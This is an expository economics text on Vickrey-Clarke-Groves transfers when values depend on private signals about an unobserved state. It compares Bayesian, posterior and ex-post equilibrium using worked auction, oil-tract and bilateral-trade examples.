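# VCG-Style Transfers with Interdependent Values and Private Signals: When Truthful Reporting Fails

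## The setting: VCG payments, private signals and an unobserved state

Mechanism design studies how to write the rules of a collective decision when the people it affects hold private information. In a standard example, a group of farmers must decide whether to build a shared drainage system, which is worth building if together they value it at more than its cost. But only each farmer knows what it is worth to him, and if he expects to pay in line with his answer, he has a reason to understate it. Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1954 that no procedure could solve this problem. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey that accompanied that year's Nobel prize in economics, most economists agreed until about 1970.

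The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism sets payments that make honesty each agent's best policy whatever the others do. The short proof assumes that each agent knows what the decision is worth to it. This assumption holds well enough in some settings but badly in many others. An oil company bidding for a tract, for example, does not know what the tract is worth to it. A rival may have some of the missing information, and nobody will have some of it until drilling starts.

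### Payoffs, transfers and reports

Take $n$ agents and a decision $x$ that affects them, such as whether to build the drainage system or which bidder gets a painting. Agent $i$ ends up with

$$u_i + t_i,$$

where $u_i$ is what the decision is worth to agent $i$ in money, and $t_i$ is its transfer, the money it receives from the mechanism. A negative transfer is a payment, so a bidder who pays 70 has $t_i = -70$.

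Economists call payoffs of this form quasi-linear. With such payoffs, an extra unit of money is worth the same to every agent, rich or poor, whatever the group decides. It therefore makes sense to add up the $u_i$ and call the decision with the largest total efficient, and a designer can shift payoff from one agent to another one for one. Agents are also risk-neutral in money, which matters once expected values enter. This assumption matters because Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that, in quite general settings without it, the only mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy (best whatever the others do) is a dictatorship, in which one agent always gets its favourite option.

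Each agent has a preference type $\theta_i$ that represents its private tastes, broadly defined to include a firm's own costs. In a direct mechanism, every agent reports a type, and fixed rules turn the reports into a decision and a set of transfers. Few real institutions work this way, but theorists study such mechanisms because, by the revelation principle, a direct mechanism with truthful reporting can reproduce any equilibrium of any mechanism.

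Suppose that in some mechanism an agent of type $\theta_i$ sends the message $m_i(\theta_i)$ in equilibrium. Let agents instead report their types, and let the designer send the corresponding messages for them. Reporting a false type $\theta_i'$ in the new mechanism has the same effect as sending $m_i(\theta_i')$ in the old one. Since the agent preferred to send $m_i(\theta_i)$ in the old mechanism, it prefers to report truthfully in the new one. This revelation principle is most useful for negative results. If no direct mechanism can make truth-telling an equilibrium for a given decision rule, no other mechanism can implement that rule in equilibrium, even with bidding rounds or questionnaires. However, the direct mechanism may have other, worse equilibria besides the truthful one.

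### VCG when each agent knows its own value

With private values, agent $i$'s payoff from the decision is $u_i(x, \theta_i)$ and depends on nobody else's type. Let $x^*(\theta)$ be a decision that maximises the sum of these payoffs for the reported types $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n)$. The Groves transfer is

$$t_i(\theta) = h_i(\theta_{-i}) + \sum_{j \neq i} u_j(x^*(\theta), \theta_j),$$

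where $\theta_{-i}$ means the reports of everyone except $i$, and $h_i$ is any function of those reports. Agent $i$ receives what the others get from the decision, plus a term that it cannot influence.

To see why this works, suppose agent $i$ has type $\theta_i$ but reports $\theta_i'$. Its payoff is

$$u_i(x^*(\theta_i', \theta_{-i}), \theta_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} u_j(x^*(\theta_i', \theta_{-i}), \theta_j) + h_i(\theta_{-i}).$$

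The first two terms add up to the total surplus from the decision, evaluated at $i$'s true type and the others' reported types. A false report affects $i$'s payoff only through the decision, and an honest report leads to $x^*(\theta_i, \theta_{-i})$, which by definition maximizes this total. Therefore no false report can do better than the truth. This argument does not assume that the others report truthfully, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, not just a best response to truthful reports.

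Suppose a drainage system costs 100 and three farmers value it at 50, 40 and 30. The total is 120, so the group should build. If we count the cost as a payoff of $-100$ to the public purse and set $h_i = 0$, each farmer's transfer is the others' total minus 100, so the farmers pay 30, 20 and 10. The first farmer gains 20 by reporting truthfully. If he claims a value of 35, the group still builds and he still pays 30. If he claims 25, the total falls to 95, the group doesn't build, and he loses the gain of 20. The mechanism's main drawback is that the payments may not match the cost. Here the farmers pay only 60 of the 100, and someone else has to cover the rest. When a VCG scheme runs a surplus instead, returning it to the participants can remove their incentive to report truthfully.

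The term $h_i$ lets the designer change how much money moves without touching incentives. The usual choice is to subtract what the others would get if agent $i$ were absent. This gives the pivot transfer, and agent $i$ then pays for the loss that its presence causes to everyone else. Apply it to the sale of a painting to three bidders who value it at 90, 70 and 40:

- The first bidder wins. The others get nothing from this decision, and without the first bidder they would have got 70 between them, because the second bidder would have won. So the first bidder's transfer is $0 - 70 = -70$.
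- The second and third bidders change nothing. The others get 90 with or without them, and their transfers are zero.

This is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. To win, the second bidder would have to bid above 90, and would then pay 90 for something worth 70 to it. With $h_i = 0$ the incentives would be the same, but the seller would have to pay each of the two losers 90.

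Vickrey proposed the second-price rule in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), along with a costlier scheme of the same kind for a public agency that buys and sells a commodity. Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 found the general class of transfers. In *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, Varian and Harris (2014) describe how Google introduced a version of the VCG auction in late 2012 for advertisements matched to the text of a web page.

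### Values that depend on a fact nobody has observed

The proof treats $u_j(x, \theta_j)$ in agent $i$'s transfer as a number that agent $j$ could simply report. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, point out that the case for honest bidding in a second-price auction requires each bidder to know what the object is worth to it. They give mineral rights as an example where bidders don't know this, because a tract's value depends on the amount and quality of the ore, how hard it is to extract and what it will sell for. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2020) adds that each oil company may commission its own geological tests, and would probably revise its estimate if it saw another company's results.

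Some vocabulary makes this precise. The state $\omega$ is a fact that affects payoffs and that no agent observes when it reports. An agent's signal $s_i$ is its private information about the state. The preference type $\theta_i$ keeps its meaning, so an agent now has two kinds of private information, what it wants and what it knows. Its payoff from a decision becomes $u_i(x, \omega, \theta_i)$. If someone could collect all the signals $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, Bayes' rule would turn them into a probability distribution over the state, the posterior $P(\omega \mid s)$. The posterior value is the agent's expected payoff under that distribution:

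$$v_i(x, \theta_i, s) = E[u_i(x, \omega, \theta_i) \mid s].$$

This notation follows *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024), which also assumes that the agents share a common prior and that an agent's tastes carry no information about the state beyond what its signal carries.

Suppose a tract holds oil worth 100 or no oil at all, with equal odds, and drilling costs either of two firms 60. Each firm runs a test that gives the right answer with probability 0.8, and for a given tract the two tests err independently. If firm 1's test is good, the chance of oil given that test alone is 0.8, and drilling is worth $80 - 60 = 20$ to firm 1 on average. If firm 2's test is also good, the chance of oil rises to about 0.94 and the posterior value is about 34. If firm 2's test is bad, the two tests cancel, the chance of oil returns to one half, and the posterior value is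 $-10$. Firm 1's honest estimate of 20 is the correct average of these two values, but the efficient decision depends on which one applies, because the tract should be drilled only if firm 2's test is also good. Even both tests together don't reveal $\omega$, since two good results still leave about a 6 per cent chance of a dry hole.

Bidding one's own estimate is now a mistake even in a second-price auction. Suppose both firms do it. Firm 1, with its good test, bids 20. Firm 2 bids the same if its test is good and nothing if its test is bad. Firm 1 then wins outright only when firm 2's test was bad, and drilling then loses 10 on average even if the tract is free. Economists call this the winner's curse. Among bidders with honest but noisy estimates, the winner tends to be the one who was too optimistic. Robert Wilson gave the first rigorous analysis of it in the late 1960s, for objects worth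 the same to every bidder.

Advertising has the same structure. An advertiser may know that a click is worth 2 euros to it, which is its preference type, but not how often people will click on an advertisement in a given slot. The click rate is the state, and each advertiser's records of past campaigns are its signal. The posterior value of one showing is 6 cents if the expected click rate given the pooled records is 3 per cent, and 2 cents if it is 1 per cent, even though the advertiser's preference type is the same in both cases.

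The model in which bidders hold signals about a common unknown goes back to Wilson. Milgrom and Weber generalized it by writing bidder $i$'s value as $V_i = u_i(S, X)$, where $X$ lists all the bidders' signals and $S$ lists other variables that affect the value, some of which the seller may know. Values are private if $S$ is empty and each $V_i$ equals the bidder's own signal $X_i$. Wilson's case is the one where $S$ has a single component and every $V_i$ equals it. Most sales lie somewhere between. Milgrom and Weber represented all of a bidder's information with one number, which they acknowledged is a substantive assumption. Splitting the type into $\theta_i$ and $s_i$ partly relaxes that assumption, and much of the later difficulty comes from having to elicit both.

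### Two ways for others to matter

Milgrom and Weber's example of a painting gives two reasons why one bidder's value might depend on other bidders. The painting may be a fake, and other bidders may have evidence about that. There may also be prestige in owning something that other bidders admire. In the first case, a rival's information matters only because it bears on a fact, the painting's authenticity, and would cease to matter if a laboratory settled the question. In the second case, the rival's taste itself enters the bidder's payoff, so it would still matter after the laboratory test.

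Under the first kind of interdependence, agent $i$'s payoff is $u_i(x, \omega, \theta_i)$, and the other agents' signals matter only through $P(\omega \mid s)$. Under the second kind, the payoff is $u_i(x, \omega, \theta)$, which depends on everyone's preference types. Bergemann and colleagues model the first kind and show that their main results fail under the second. McLean and Postlewaite (2006), in *Implementation with Interdependent Valuations*, also model the first kind, and they observe that private values are the special case with only one possible state, where signals carry no information about the state.

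The distinction is not firm, though. McLean and Postlewaite also note that one can always rewrite a payoff that depends on other agents' types as one that depends on a state, by defining the state as the list of types. The algebra still works, but the relabelling changes what an outsider would have to observe to learn the state. Clicks and barrels are recorded, but a rival's private admiration for a painting usually isn't. From here on, "interdependent values" means the first kind unless the text says otherwise.

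When one agent's value depends on what another knows, truthful reporting can rarely be optimal against every possible report by the others, so the literature uses weaker notions of equilibrium that assume the others are truthful. The efficient decision is still easy to state as the $x$ that maximises the sum of the posterior values $v_i(x, \theta_i, s)$, but the transfer is harder.

Groves's original paper, *Incentives in Teams* (1973), already allowed for uncertainty. In it, the head of a conglomerate collects messages from the managers of its subunits and then makes a decision that affects them all. The head pays each manager the payoff that the head expects the other subunits to get, given all the messages, less a constant. Groves assumed that the subunits' circumstances were statistically independent, expressly to rule out what he called "informational externalities", and his proof uses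 that assumption. One manager's message could therefore affect another subunit's payoff by changing the head's decision, but not by changing the head's beliefs about that subunit's circumstances.

The oil tract example violates this condition because firm 1's test is evidence about what the tract is worth to firm 2. If a transfer pays firm 1 according to firm 2's expected value, firm 1's own report can change that expected value. The original formula uses the actual value $u_j(x, \omega, \theta_j)$, but nobody knows it, including firm 2, so the transfer needs a substitute.

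## Bayesian, posterior and ex-post equilibrium

A designer has to decide how strong a guarantee of honesty to aim for before looking for a substitute for the unknown value $u_j(x, \omega, \theta_j)$. Bayesian, posterior and ex-post equilibrium differ mainly in what an agent knows when it checks whether its report was the best one available. In a Bayesian equilibrium it knows only its own type, in a posterior equilibrium it also knows whatever the mechanism has made public, and in an ex-post equilibrium it knows everything that the other agents know.

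Write $z_i = (\theta_i, s_i)$ for agent $i$'s full type, its tastes and its signal together. Let $z$ be everyone's true types and $r$ everyone's reports. If the agents report $r$ when the truth is $z$, agent $i$ expects

$$U_i(r \mid z) = v_i(x(r), \theta_i, s) + t_i(r).$$

The reports determine the decision and the transfer, but the true signals $s$ determine what the decision is worth.

### What an agent knows when it checks its report

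In a Bayesian equilibrium, the agent knows its own type, has beliefs about the others' types and expects the others to be honest. Truthful reporting is a Bayesian equilibrium if, for every type $z_i$ and every false report $r_i$,

$$E[U_i(z_i, z_{-i} \mid z) \mid z_i] \ge E[U_i(r_i, z_{-i} \mid z) \mid z_i].$$

The expectation averages over the others' types, so truthful reporting may be a bad choice against some types as long as it is the best choice on average.

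In an ex-post equilibrium, the agent still expects honesty from the others, but it would stand by its report even after learning their types. The inequality has to hold for every profile $z$ separately:

$$U_i(z_i, z_{-i} \mid z) \ge U_i(r_i, z_{-i} \mid z).$$

Averaging these inequalities over any beliefs gives the Bayesian one, so every ex-post equilibrium is also Bayesian. The converse is false.

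A dominant strategy also has to survive lies by the others. For every $z$, every $r_i$ and every $r_{-i}$,

$$U_i(z_i, r_{-i} \mid z) \ge U_i(r_i, r_{-i} \mid z).$$

With private values, this condition is equivalent to the ex-post condition, because agent $j$'s true type affects agent $i$ only through $j$'s report. A lie by $j$ therefore has the same effect on $i$ as an honest report by some other type of $j$. With interdependent values, the two conditions are not equivalent.

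For example, suppose a government sells the oil tract to firm 1 for 15 if both firms report good tests, and otherwise leaves it undrilled. Firm 2 receives nothing in either case, so it has no reason to lie. If both tests are good, the tract is worth about 34 to firm 1, which gains 19 by being honest. If firm 1's test is bad and firm 2's is good, firm 1 would lose 25 by lying, because it would pay 15 for a tract worth $-10$. Honesty is therefore an ex-post equilibrium. But suppose firm 2 has a bad test and reports a good one, out of malice or by mistake. If firm 1 honestly reports its good test, it pays 15, a price meant for a tract with two good tests, and gets one worth $-10$. It loses 25, whereas it would have lost nothing by reporting a bad test.

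### Two ways to extend dominance

*Fair Division with Interdependent Values* (2023) gives the same explanation in terms of knowledge: once one agent misreports its signal, another may no longer know its own value. Chung and Ely (2019) state in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* that in general no efficient mechanism gives the players dominant strategies when values are interdependent. How much a designer can still achieve depends on what "dominant" means, and Feng and Wu (2026) distinguish two meanings in *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness*.

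Ex-post strategy-proofness means that truthful reporting is optimal whatever the others report and whatever their true types are, which is the dominance inequality above. Feng and Wu test it on an auction with two bidders, where bidder $i$'s value is $s_i + \beta s_j$ and $\beta$ measures how much the rival's signal matters. Signals are multiples of $1/K$ between 0 and 1, so a larger $K$ puts them closer together.

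For a fixed report by the rival, let $\Delta q$ and $\Delta \tau$ be the increases in a bidder's chance of winning and payment when the bidder raises their report one step to $s_i$. A bidder with signal $s_i$ must be willing to take this step even if the rival's true signal is 0, so $\Delta \tau \le s_i \Delta q$. A bidder with signal $s_i - 1/K$ must not gain from taking it even if the rival's true signal is 1, so $\Delta \tau \ge (s_i - 1/K + \beta) \Delta q$. Both can hold with a positive $\Delta q$ only if $\beta \le 1/K$.

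Suppose, for example, that $K = 10$, $\beta = 0.2$ and the signals are 0.4 and 0.5. The extra chance of winning would have to cost at most 0.5 per unit of probability to attract the higher type and at least 0.6 to deter the lower one, which is impossible. In general, if $\beta K > 1$, a bidder's report cannot affect its own chance of winning. If $\beta K \le 1$, any rule works if higher reports win at least as often as lower ones. With continuous signals, even a tiny $\beta$ leaves only the rules that ignore the bidder's own report. *Constant Approximation for Private Interdependent Valuations* (2023) calls ex-post incentive compatibility the strongest possible concept under interdependence. Feng and Wu's condition is stronger and sometimes attainable, but the 2023 claim is nearly true when signals are continuous.

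Interim strategy-proofness asks less. Honesty has to be optimal against every strategy the others might use, but only on average over their types. For every strategy profile $\sigma_{-i}$ of the others,

$$E[U_i(z_i, \sigma_{-i}(z_{-i}) \mid z) \mid z_i] \ge E[U_i(r_i, \sigma_{-i}(z_{-i}) \mid z) \mid z_i].$$

The second-price auction fails even this requirement. In *Interim Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023), Feng and Wu consider two bidders with independent signals, uniform between 0 and 1, and values $s_i + \beta(s_j - \tfrac12)$. A bidder who knows only its own signal expects the object to be worth $s_i$. Suppose bidder 1 has signal 0.5 and bids 0.5, while bidder 2 bids 1 when its signal is at least 0.5 and just under 0.5 otherwise. Bidder 1 then wins only when bidder 2's signal is below 0.5, and pays about 0.5 for an object worth $0.5 - \beta/4$ on average.

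Bidder 1's bid matters only against certain bids by its rival, and the rival can choose which signals go with those bids. Feng and Wu avoid this problem with a lottery. If the bids are $b_i$ and $b_j$, bidder $i$ wins with probability $\tfrac12 + (b_i - b_j)/2$ and pays $b_i^2/4$, whether or not it wins. Raising the bid by a small amount $\Delta$ adds $\Delta/2$ to the chance of winning whatever the rival bids, so the rival's strategy does not affect bidder $i$'s choice. The extra chance is worth $s_i \Delta/2$ and costs about $b_i \Delta/2$, so the best bid is $s_i$. The lottery is inefficient, because a bidder with signal 0.1 still beats one with signal 0.9 a tenth of the time. Under some regularity conditions, a bidder's chance of winning in any interim strategy-proof auction is the sum of a function of its own bid and a function of its rivals' bids. A rule that always sells to the highest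 bidder does not have this form.

### An equilibrium that depends on what the mechanism discloses

Posterior equilibrium lies between Bayesian and ex-post equilibrium. Green and Laffont (1987) defined it in *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem*, with a joint venture in mind. Two prospective partners each hold private information about whether the venture would be profitable. They talk without commitment and sign a contract only when neither has anything further to say. By then each has learned something from the other's messages and can still change its position or walk away. Green and Laffont therefore asked which decision rules leave both partners content with their own messages after hearing each other's.

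In general, let agent $i$ send a message $m_i = \sigma_i(z_i)$, which need not be a full report of its type. Let $d$ be whatever the mechanism then makes public. The strategies form a posterior equilibrium if, for every alternative message $m_i'$,

$$E[v_i(x(m), \theta_i, s) + t_i(m) \mid z_i, d] \ge E[v_i(x(m_i', m_{-i}), \theta_i, s) + t_i(m_i', m_{-i}) \mid z_i, d].$$

Green and Laffont's model has no money, so the $t_i$ are zero, and $d$ consists of all the messages. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation*, allow the disclosure to vary. If the mechanism discloses every type, conditioning on $d$ leaves nothing to average over, and the inequality becomes the ex-post one. If it discloses nothing, the agent knows only $z_i$, and the inequality becomes the Bayesian one.

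The revelation principle fails for posterior equilibrium, so a designer can no longer consider only direct mechanisms. If the two partners report everything they know and both reports become public, each partner learns whether the venture is good for it. If it is good, the partner wants to have sent the message that makes the venture most likely, and if it is bad, the message that makes it least likely. Green and Laffont conclude that honest reports can survive only if the decision never varies or neither partner's verdict on the venture depends on the observations. A mechanism that asks only for a "yes" or a "no" can do better. A partner who hears "yes" learns that the other's observation is above some cut-off, but not by how much, and may have no reason to change its own answer.

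Allowing fewer messages reveals less information, which makes the equilibrium easier to sustain, but it also limits how closely the decision can depend on what the partners know. This trade-off is severe in Green and Laffont's two-person problem, where the probability of going ahead can take at most two values and a step-shaped boundary separates the observations that lead to each.

Harasha (2024), in *Private Posterior Implementation in Collective Decision Problems*, reports that Axel Niemeyer extended the result in 2022 to groups of three or more agents, where posterior equilibrium allows essentially only score voting. In score voting, each agent picks a whole number from its own list, and the group accepts the proposal if the total exceeds a quota. Majority rule is the simplest case. Harasha also considers the case where agents send their messages to a trusted collector, who announces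 only the final choice. Each agent then learns less about the others than it would from seeing their messages, so it has fewer reasons for regret.

Because the revelation principle fails here, proving that no direct mechanism with public reports works doesn't by itself rule out a mechanism with coarser messages. The literature's terminology can obscure this. Bergemann and colleagues use "posterior equilibrium" for direct mechanisms in which the reported types become known, and note that it coincides with ex-post equilibrium in this case, although the two generally differ.

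### A second-price auction with two-part signals

Jehiel and colleagues give an example where the difference matters. Two bidders compete in a second-price auction. Bidder $i$ privately knows two numbers, $p_i$ and $c_i$, and values the object at

$$v_i = p_i + c_i c_j.$$

All four numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The first term is private. The second depends on the rival's $c_j$, which matters more to a bidder whose own $c_i$ is high. Each bidder has two numbers but submits only one bid, so many types submit the same bid.

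To find the equilibrium, let $\bar c(x)$ be the average $c_j$ among rival types who bid $x$. A bidder who wins against a bid of $x$ pays $x$ for an object worth $p_i + c_i \bar c(x)$ on average. It should win whenever this exceeds $x$, so its bid $b$ is the point where it is indifferent:

$$b = p_i + c_i \bar c(b).$$

For a given $b$, this equation describes a straight line in the square of possible pairs $(p_i, c_i)$, and every type on the line submits the same bid.

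For bids up to $4/9$, the solution is $\bar c(b) = \tfrac23 \sqrt b$. To check it, note that the types who bid at most $b$ fill a triangle with sides $b$ along the $p$-axis and $\tfrac32 \sqrt b$ along the $c$-axis. The area of the triangle is $\tfrac34 b^{3/2}$, and the total of $c$ over it is $\tfrac38 b^2$. As $b$ grows, the total grows at the rate $\tfrac34 b$ and the area at the rate $\tfrac98 \sqrt b$, and the ratio of the two is $\tfrac23 \sqrt b$. (Jehiel and colleagues print lines that imply $\sqrt{b/2}$, which is slightly higher. Their figure follows from treating all points on a line as equally likely, but neighbouring lines lie closer together where $c$ is high. The correction leaves their argument intact.)

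Take a bidder with $p = 0.16$ and $c = 0.5$, who bids 0.36. Suppose its rival bids 0.25, and the auctioneer publishes both bids. Bidders who bid 0.25 have an average $c$ of one third, so the object is worth about 0.33 to the winner, who pays 0.25 and does not regret winning. The same reasoning covers any rival bid $x$. The bidder wins exactly when $p_i + c_i \bar c(x) > x$, which is when it would have chosen to win had it known $x$ in advance. The equilibrium is therefore a posterior equilibrium when the auctioneer publishes the bids.

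The equilibrium fails if the types are published. A rival with $p = 0.25$ and $c = 0$ bids 0.25, and so does a rival with $p = 0$ and $c = 0.75$. A winner who beats the first rival gets an object worth 0.16 to it and has overpaid by 0.09, whereas the object is worth about 0.54 to a winner who beats the second. Losers can also have regrets. A bidder with $p = 0.15$ and $c = 0.3$ bids 0.25 and loses to a rival with $p = 0$ and $c = 0.9$, who bids 0.36. If the loser had known the rival's type, it would have valued the object at 0.42 and outbid the rival.

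Jehiel and colleagues apply their earlier impossibility theorem to show that, whatever the prices, only trivial allocation rules have an ex-post equilibrium here if one of the bidders must get the object. They credit Sushil Bikhchandani with observing that ex-post implementation becomes possible if the seller may keep it.

The posterior equilibrium is inefficient. The product $c_1 c_2$ enters both bidders' values equally, so an efficient rule would give the object to the bidder with the higher $p$. But in the auction, a bidder with $p = 0.16$ and $c = 0.5$ beats one with $p = 0.25$ and $c = 0$.

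### Knowing the types is not knowing the state

"Ex post" can refer to the moment when everyone's types are known or to the moment when the state is known. In the equilibrium definitions above, it means that types are known but the state may not be, so the value $v_i(x, \theta_i, s)$ is still an average over the states that are possible given the signals.

Suppose there are two boxes of five balls, some of them red. Agent 1 counts the red balls in one box and agent 2 counts those in the other, and then all ten balls go into an urn. A ticket pays 10 if a ball drawn at random from the urn is red, so its posterior value given both counts is their sum, $s_1 + s_2$. A seller offers agent 1 the ticket for 6 whenever the reported counts add up to at least 6. Agent 2 receives nothing whatever the reports, so has no reason to lie. If both agents report truthfully, agent 1 gets the ticket exactly when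 its posterior value is at least its price, so truthful reporting is an ex-post equilibrium.

Suppose both counts are 4. The ticket's expected value is 8, so agent 1 expects to gain 2 by buying it for 6. Agent 1 will report honestly even if it learns agent 2's count first. But with probability 1/5 the ball is white, and agent 1 has then paid 6 for nothing and would have done better to report no red balls.

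This regret doesn't violate the equilibrium, which only requires comparing an expected gain of 2 with a gain of 0. The seller couldn't remove the regret by choosing a different fixed price. After a red ball, agent 1 wants the ticket at any price below 10, and after a white ball it doesn't want the ticket at any positive price. No single report can be best in both cases unless the report doesn't affect the outcome. Requiring honesty without regret in every state would therefore rule out nearly every useful decision made before the state is known. Requiring honesty to be best only in expectation is weaker, but it assumes that agents are risk-neutral, since an agent that cared about the size of its losses would not judge the ticket by its average value alone.

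Bergemann and colleagues prefer the word "posterior" because uncertainty about the state matters so much in their setting. Chung and Ely call an allocation "ex post efficient" when it is best given everyone's types, and their model has no further uncertainty. From here on, the "ex-post" in "ex-post equilibrium" means that the types are known but the state may not be.

### What the stronger notions buy

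A designer who relies on Bayesian equilibrium needs to know what the agents believe about each other's types, about each other's beliefs, and so on. In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris asked what a designer can achieve without that knowledge. They found that a specific decision rule can be implemented in Bayesian equilibrium for all possible beliefs only if it can also be implemented in ex-post equilibrium.

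As before, averaging the ex-post inequalities over the others' types gives the Bayesian inequalities. The converse holds, roughly, because an agent may be certain that the others have the types $z_{-i}$, and its Bayesian inequality is then the ex-post inequality at $z_{-i}$. The mechanism has to work for all such agents, so it has to satisfy all the ex-post inequalities. The equivalence also holds when agents have quasi-linear payoffs and the designer can choose transfers freely, but it can fail when the transfers have to balance.

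Ex-post equilibrium also removes the incentive to spy on rivals. In the first oil example, firm 1 would pay nothing for an early look at firm 2's test, because it would report the same thing whatever it saw. In a merely Bayesian equilibrium, agents may spend money to learn what their rivals know, which is wasteful for the group.

Information can also leak while a mechanism is running. Someone may intercept bids in an online auction, and on a blockchain (a public ledger of transactions) fast participants can see other people's orders before the ledger records them. Häfner, Pycia and Zeng (2026), in *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage*, study a designer who cannot control who sees whose moves. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction have private values of 80 and 50, and the first bids 40. If the second sees this bid, it can offer 41 and win, although it values the object less. They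 call an equilibrium leakage-proof if no player uses leaked information. They prove that a game delivers the same expected payoffs under every pattern of leaks only if it has such an equilibrium after the parts that play never reaches are removed.

Leakage-proofness differs from ex-post equilibrium because it concerns leaked actions instead of leaked types. Ex-post equilibria without randomisation are always leakage-proof, but the converse is false. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until a bidder accepts it. A bidder who accepts at 40 and then learns that its rival would have waited until 20 will wish it had waited longer, so the bidders' equilibrium is not ex-post. Häfner and colleagues show that the auction is nevertheless leakage-proof if only one bidder can act at each step, because there is then no simultaneous move to leak. They also prove that leakage-proofness is equivalent to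 a version of posterior equilibrium for games with several stages.

Even in an ex-post equilibrium, an agent still has to guess how the others will behave. In an ordinary second-price auction, for example, one bidder can always bid an enormous sum while the others always bid zero, and nobody gains by deviating even after learning everyone's values. Chung and Ely show that VCG mechanisms adapted to interdependent values generally have many ex-post equilibria, most of them inefficient. They looked for conditions under which only the efficient equilibrium survives repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies, meaning those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. With two bidders, the standard single-crossing condition is enough. It requires, roughly, that a bidder's signal affect its own value more than its rival's. With three or more bidders, in a symmetric linear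 model, a bidder's own signal has to affect its value more than all the other bidders' signals combined.

### What they cost

In some settings, the stronger guarantees rule out nearly every useful mechanism. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski, Eden and colleagues, 2025) considers a seller who owns an object and knows its quality $x_s$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The object is worth $x_s + \varepsilon$ to the seller and $c x_s$ to a buyer who doesn't know the quality. Let $c = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Trade is then efficient unless the quality is below about 0.01. If both parties must be willing to take part after learning the quality, they cannot trade an object of quality 0, which is worth 0.1 to the seller and nothing to the buyer. Incentive compatibility for the seller requires that the probability of trade never rises with quality, because a better object is worth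 more to the seller if she keeps it. So they never trade, and the seller keeps the object, whose expected value to her is 0.6.

A posted price of 1.1 does much better. The seller always accepts, since the object is never worth more than 1.1 to it. The buyer expects a value of 5 and accepts too. The outcome is almost fully efficient, although the buyer regrets the purchase whenever the quality turns out to be below 0.11. Only the ex-post participation requirement rules out this price, although Dobzinski and colleagues present the example as a case against ex-post incentive compatibility and ex-post participation together. The posted price is ex-post incentive compatible because it leads to the same trade whatever the seller reports.

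Bayesian equilibrium does not guarantee trade either. In another of their examples, buyer and seller have signals $x_b$ and $x_s$, both uniform between 0 and 1, and the object is worth $x_b + 2x_s$ to the buyer and $x_s + 2x_b$ to the seller. At a posted price $P$, the buyer accepts if its signal is above some threshold $t_b$, and the seller accepts if its signal is below some threshold $t_s$. Each should assume that the other accepts, since otherwise its own answer makes no difference. If the seller accepts, its average signal is $t_s/2$, so the buyer at the threshold is willing to trade only if $t_b + t_s \ge P$. If the buyer accepts, its average signal is $(1 + t_b)/2$, so the seller at the threshold is willing to trade only if $t_s + 1 + t_b \le P$. These conditions cannot both hold, so no price leads to trade.

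Sato and Shirakawa (2025), in *Allocating Common-Value Goods*, study a designer who wants to give away as many units of a good as possible without using money, as a health authority might with a vaccine. The good is equally likely to be worth $+1$ or $-1$ to everyone, and each agent has a private belief about which it is. An agent who thinks the good has a 40 per cent chance of being worth $+1$ will refuse it, but would accept if the others' information raised its odds from 2 to 3 to at least even. A mechanism can exploit this by giving the good to pessimists only when the other reports are favourable enough, but this works only if the pessimists trust those reports. Sato and Shirakawa find that requiring dominant strategies in their model leaves only a trivial solution.

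The optimal Bayesian mechanism uses the others' information, but it still excludes the most pessimistic agents, even when pooling everyone's information would have persuaded them to accept. It does so because if pessimists received the good only when the evidence was strong, optimists would be tempted to pose as pessimists to get the same protection.

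## The efficient allocation rule and the role of ties

Whichever notion of equilibrium a designer adopts, the designer still has to choose the decision rule that the reports will feed into. The usual target is efficiency. For every profile of types, an efficient allocation rule picks a decision from the set

$$X^*(\theta, s) = \arg\max_{x \in X} \sum_i v_i(x, \theta_i, s),$$

where $X$ contains all the feasible decisions and $v_i$ is agent $i$'s posterior value. The definition uses a set because several decisions may tie for the largest total. With private values, the designer can choose among tied decisions in any way at all. With interdependent values, that choice can determine whether honest reporting is possible.

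### Existence, uniqueness and hindsight

An efficient decision always exists if payoffs are continuous and the sets of decisions and states are compact (closed and bounded), as Bergemann and colleagues assume. Averaging a continuous payoff over the possible states gives a posterior value that is continuous in the decision, and a continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum. Without compactness there may be no best decision. For example, if a group can choose any number below 1 and its surplus equals that number, a slightly larger choice is always better. If there are finitely many decisions, as in McLean and Postlewaite's model, at least one decision must have the largest total payoff.

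Uniqueness of the efficient decision requires further assumptions. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, two agents choose a number $x$, and agent $i$ loses $(x - \theta_i - \omega)^2$. Their total expected payoff is strictly concave in $x$, so it peaks only at the average of the two preference types plus the expected state. The sale of an indivisible object lacks this strict concavity, and two bidders with the same posterior value tie. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, also allow lotteries, and call a rule efficient if it gives positive probability only to decisions that maximise the total.

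Efficiency is relative to the agents' pooled information. *Efficient Auctions With Common Values* (Ciupan, 2018) defines an efficient auction as one that maximises welfare conditional on the information available. On the oil tract from earlier, drilling is efficient after two good tests, but one time in 17 the hole is dry and the firm loses 60. Someone who already knew the state would skip the dry holes and gain about 38 on average instead of 34. No rule that has to decide before anyone drills can achieve that higher average.

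### Why ties are harmless with private values

With private values and a Groves transfer, an agent's payoff is the total surplus plus a term it cannot influence. Tied decisions have the same total surplus, so the agent doesn't care which one the designer picks.

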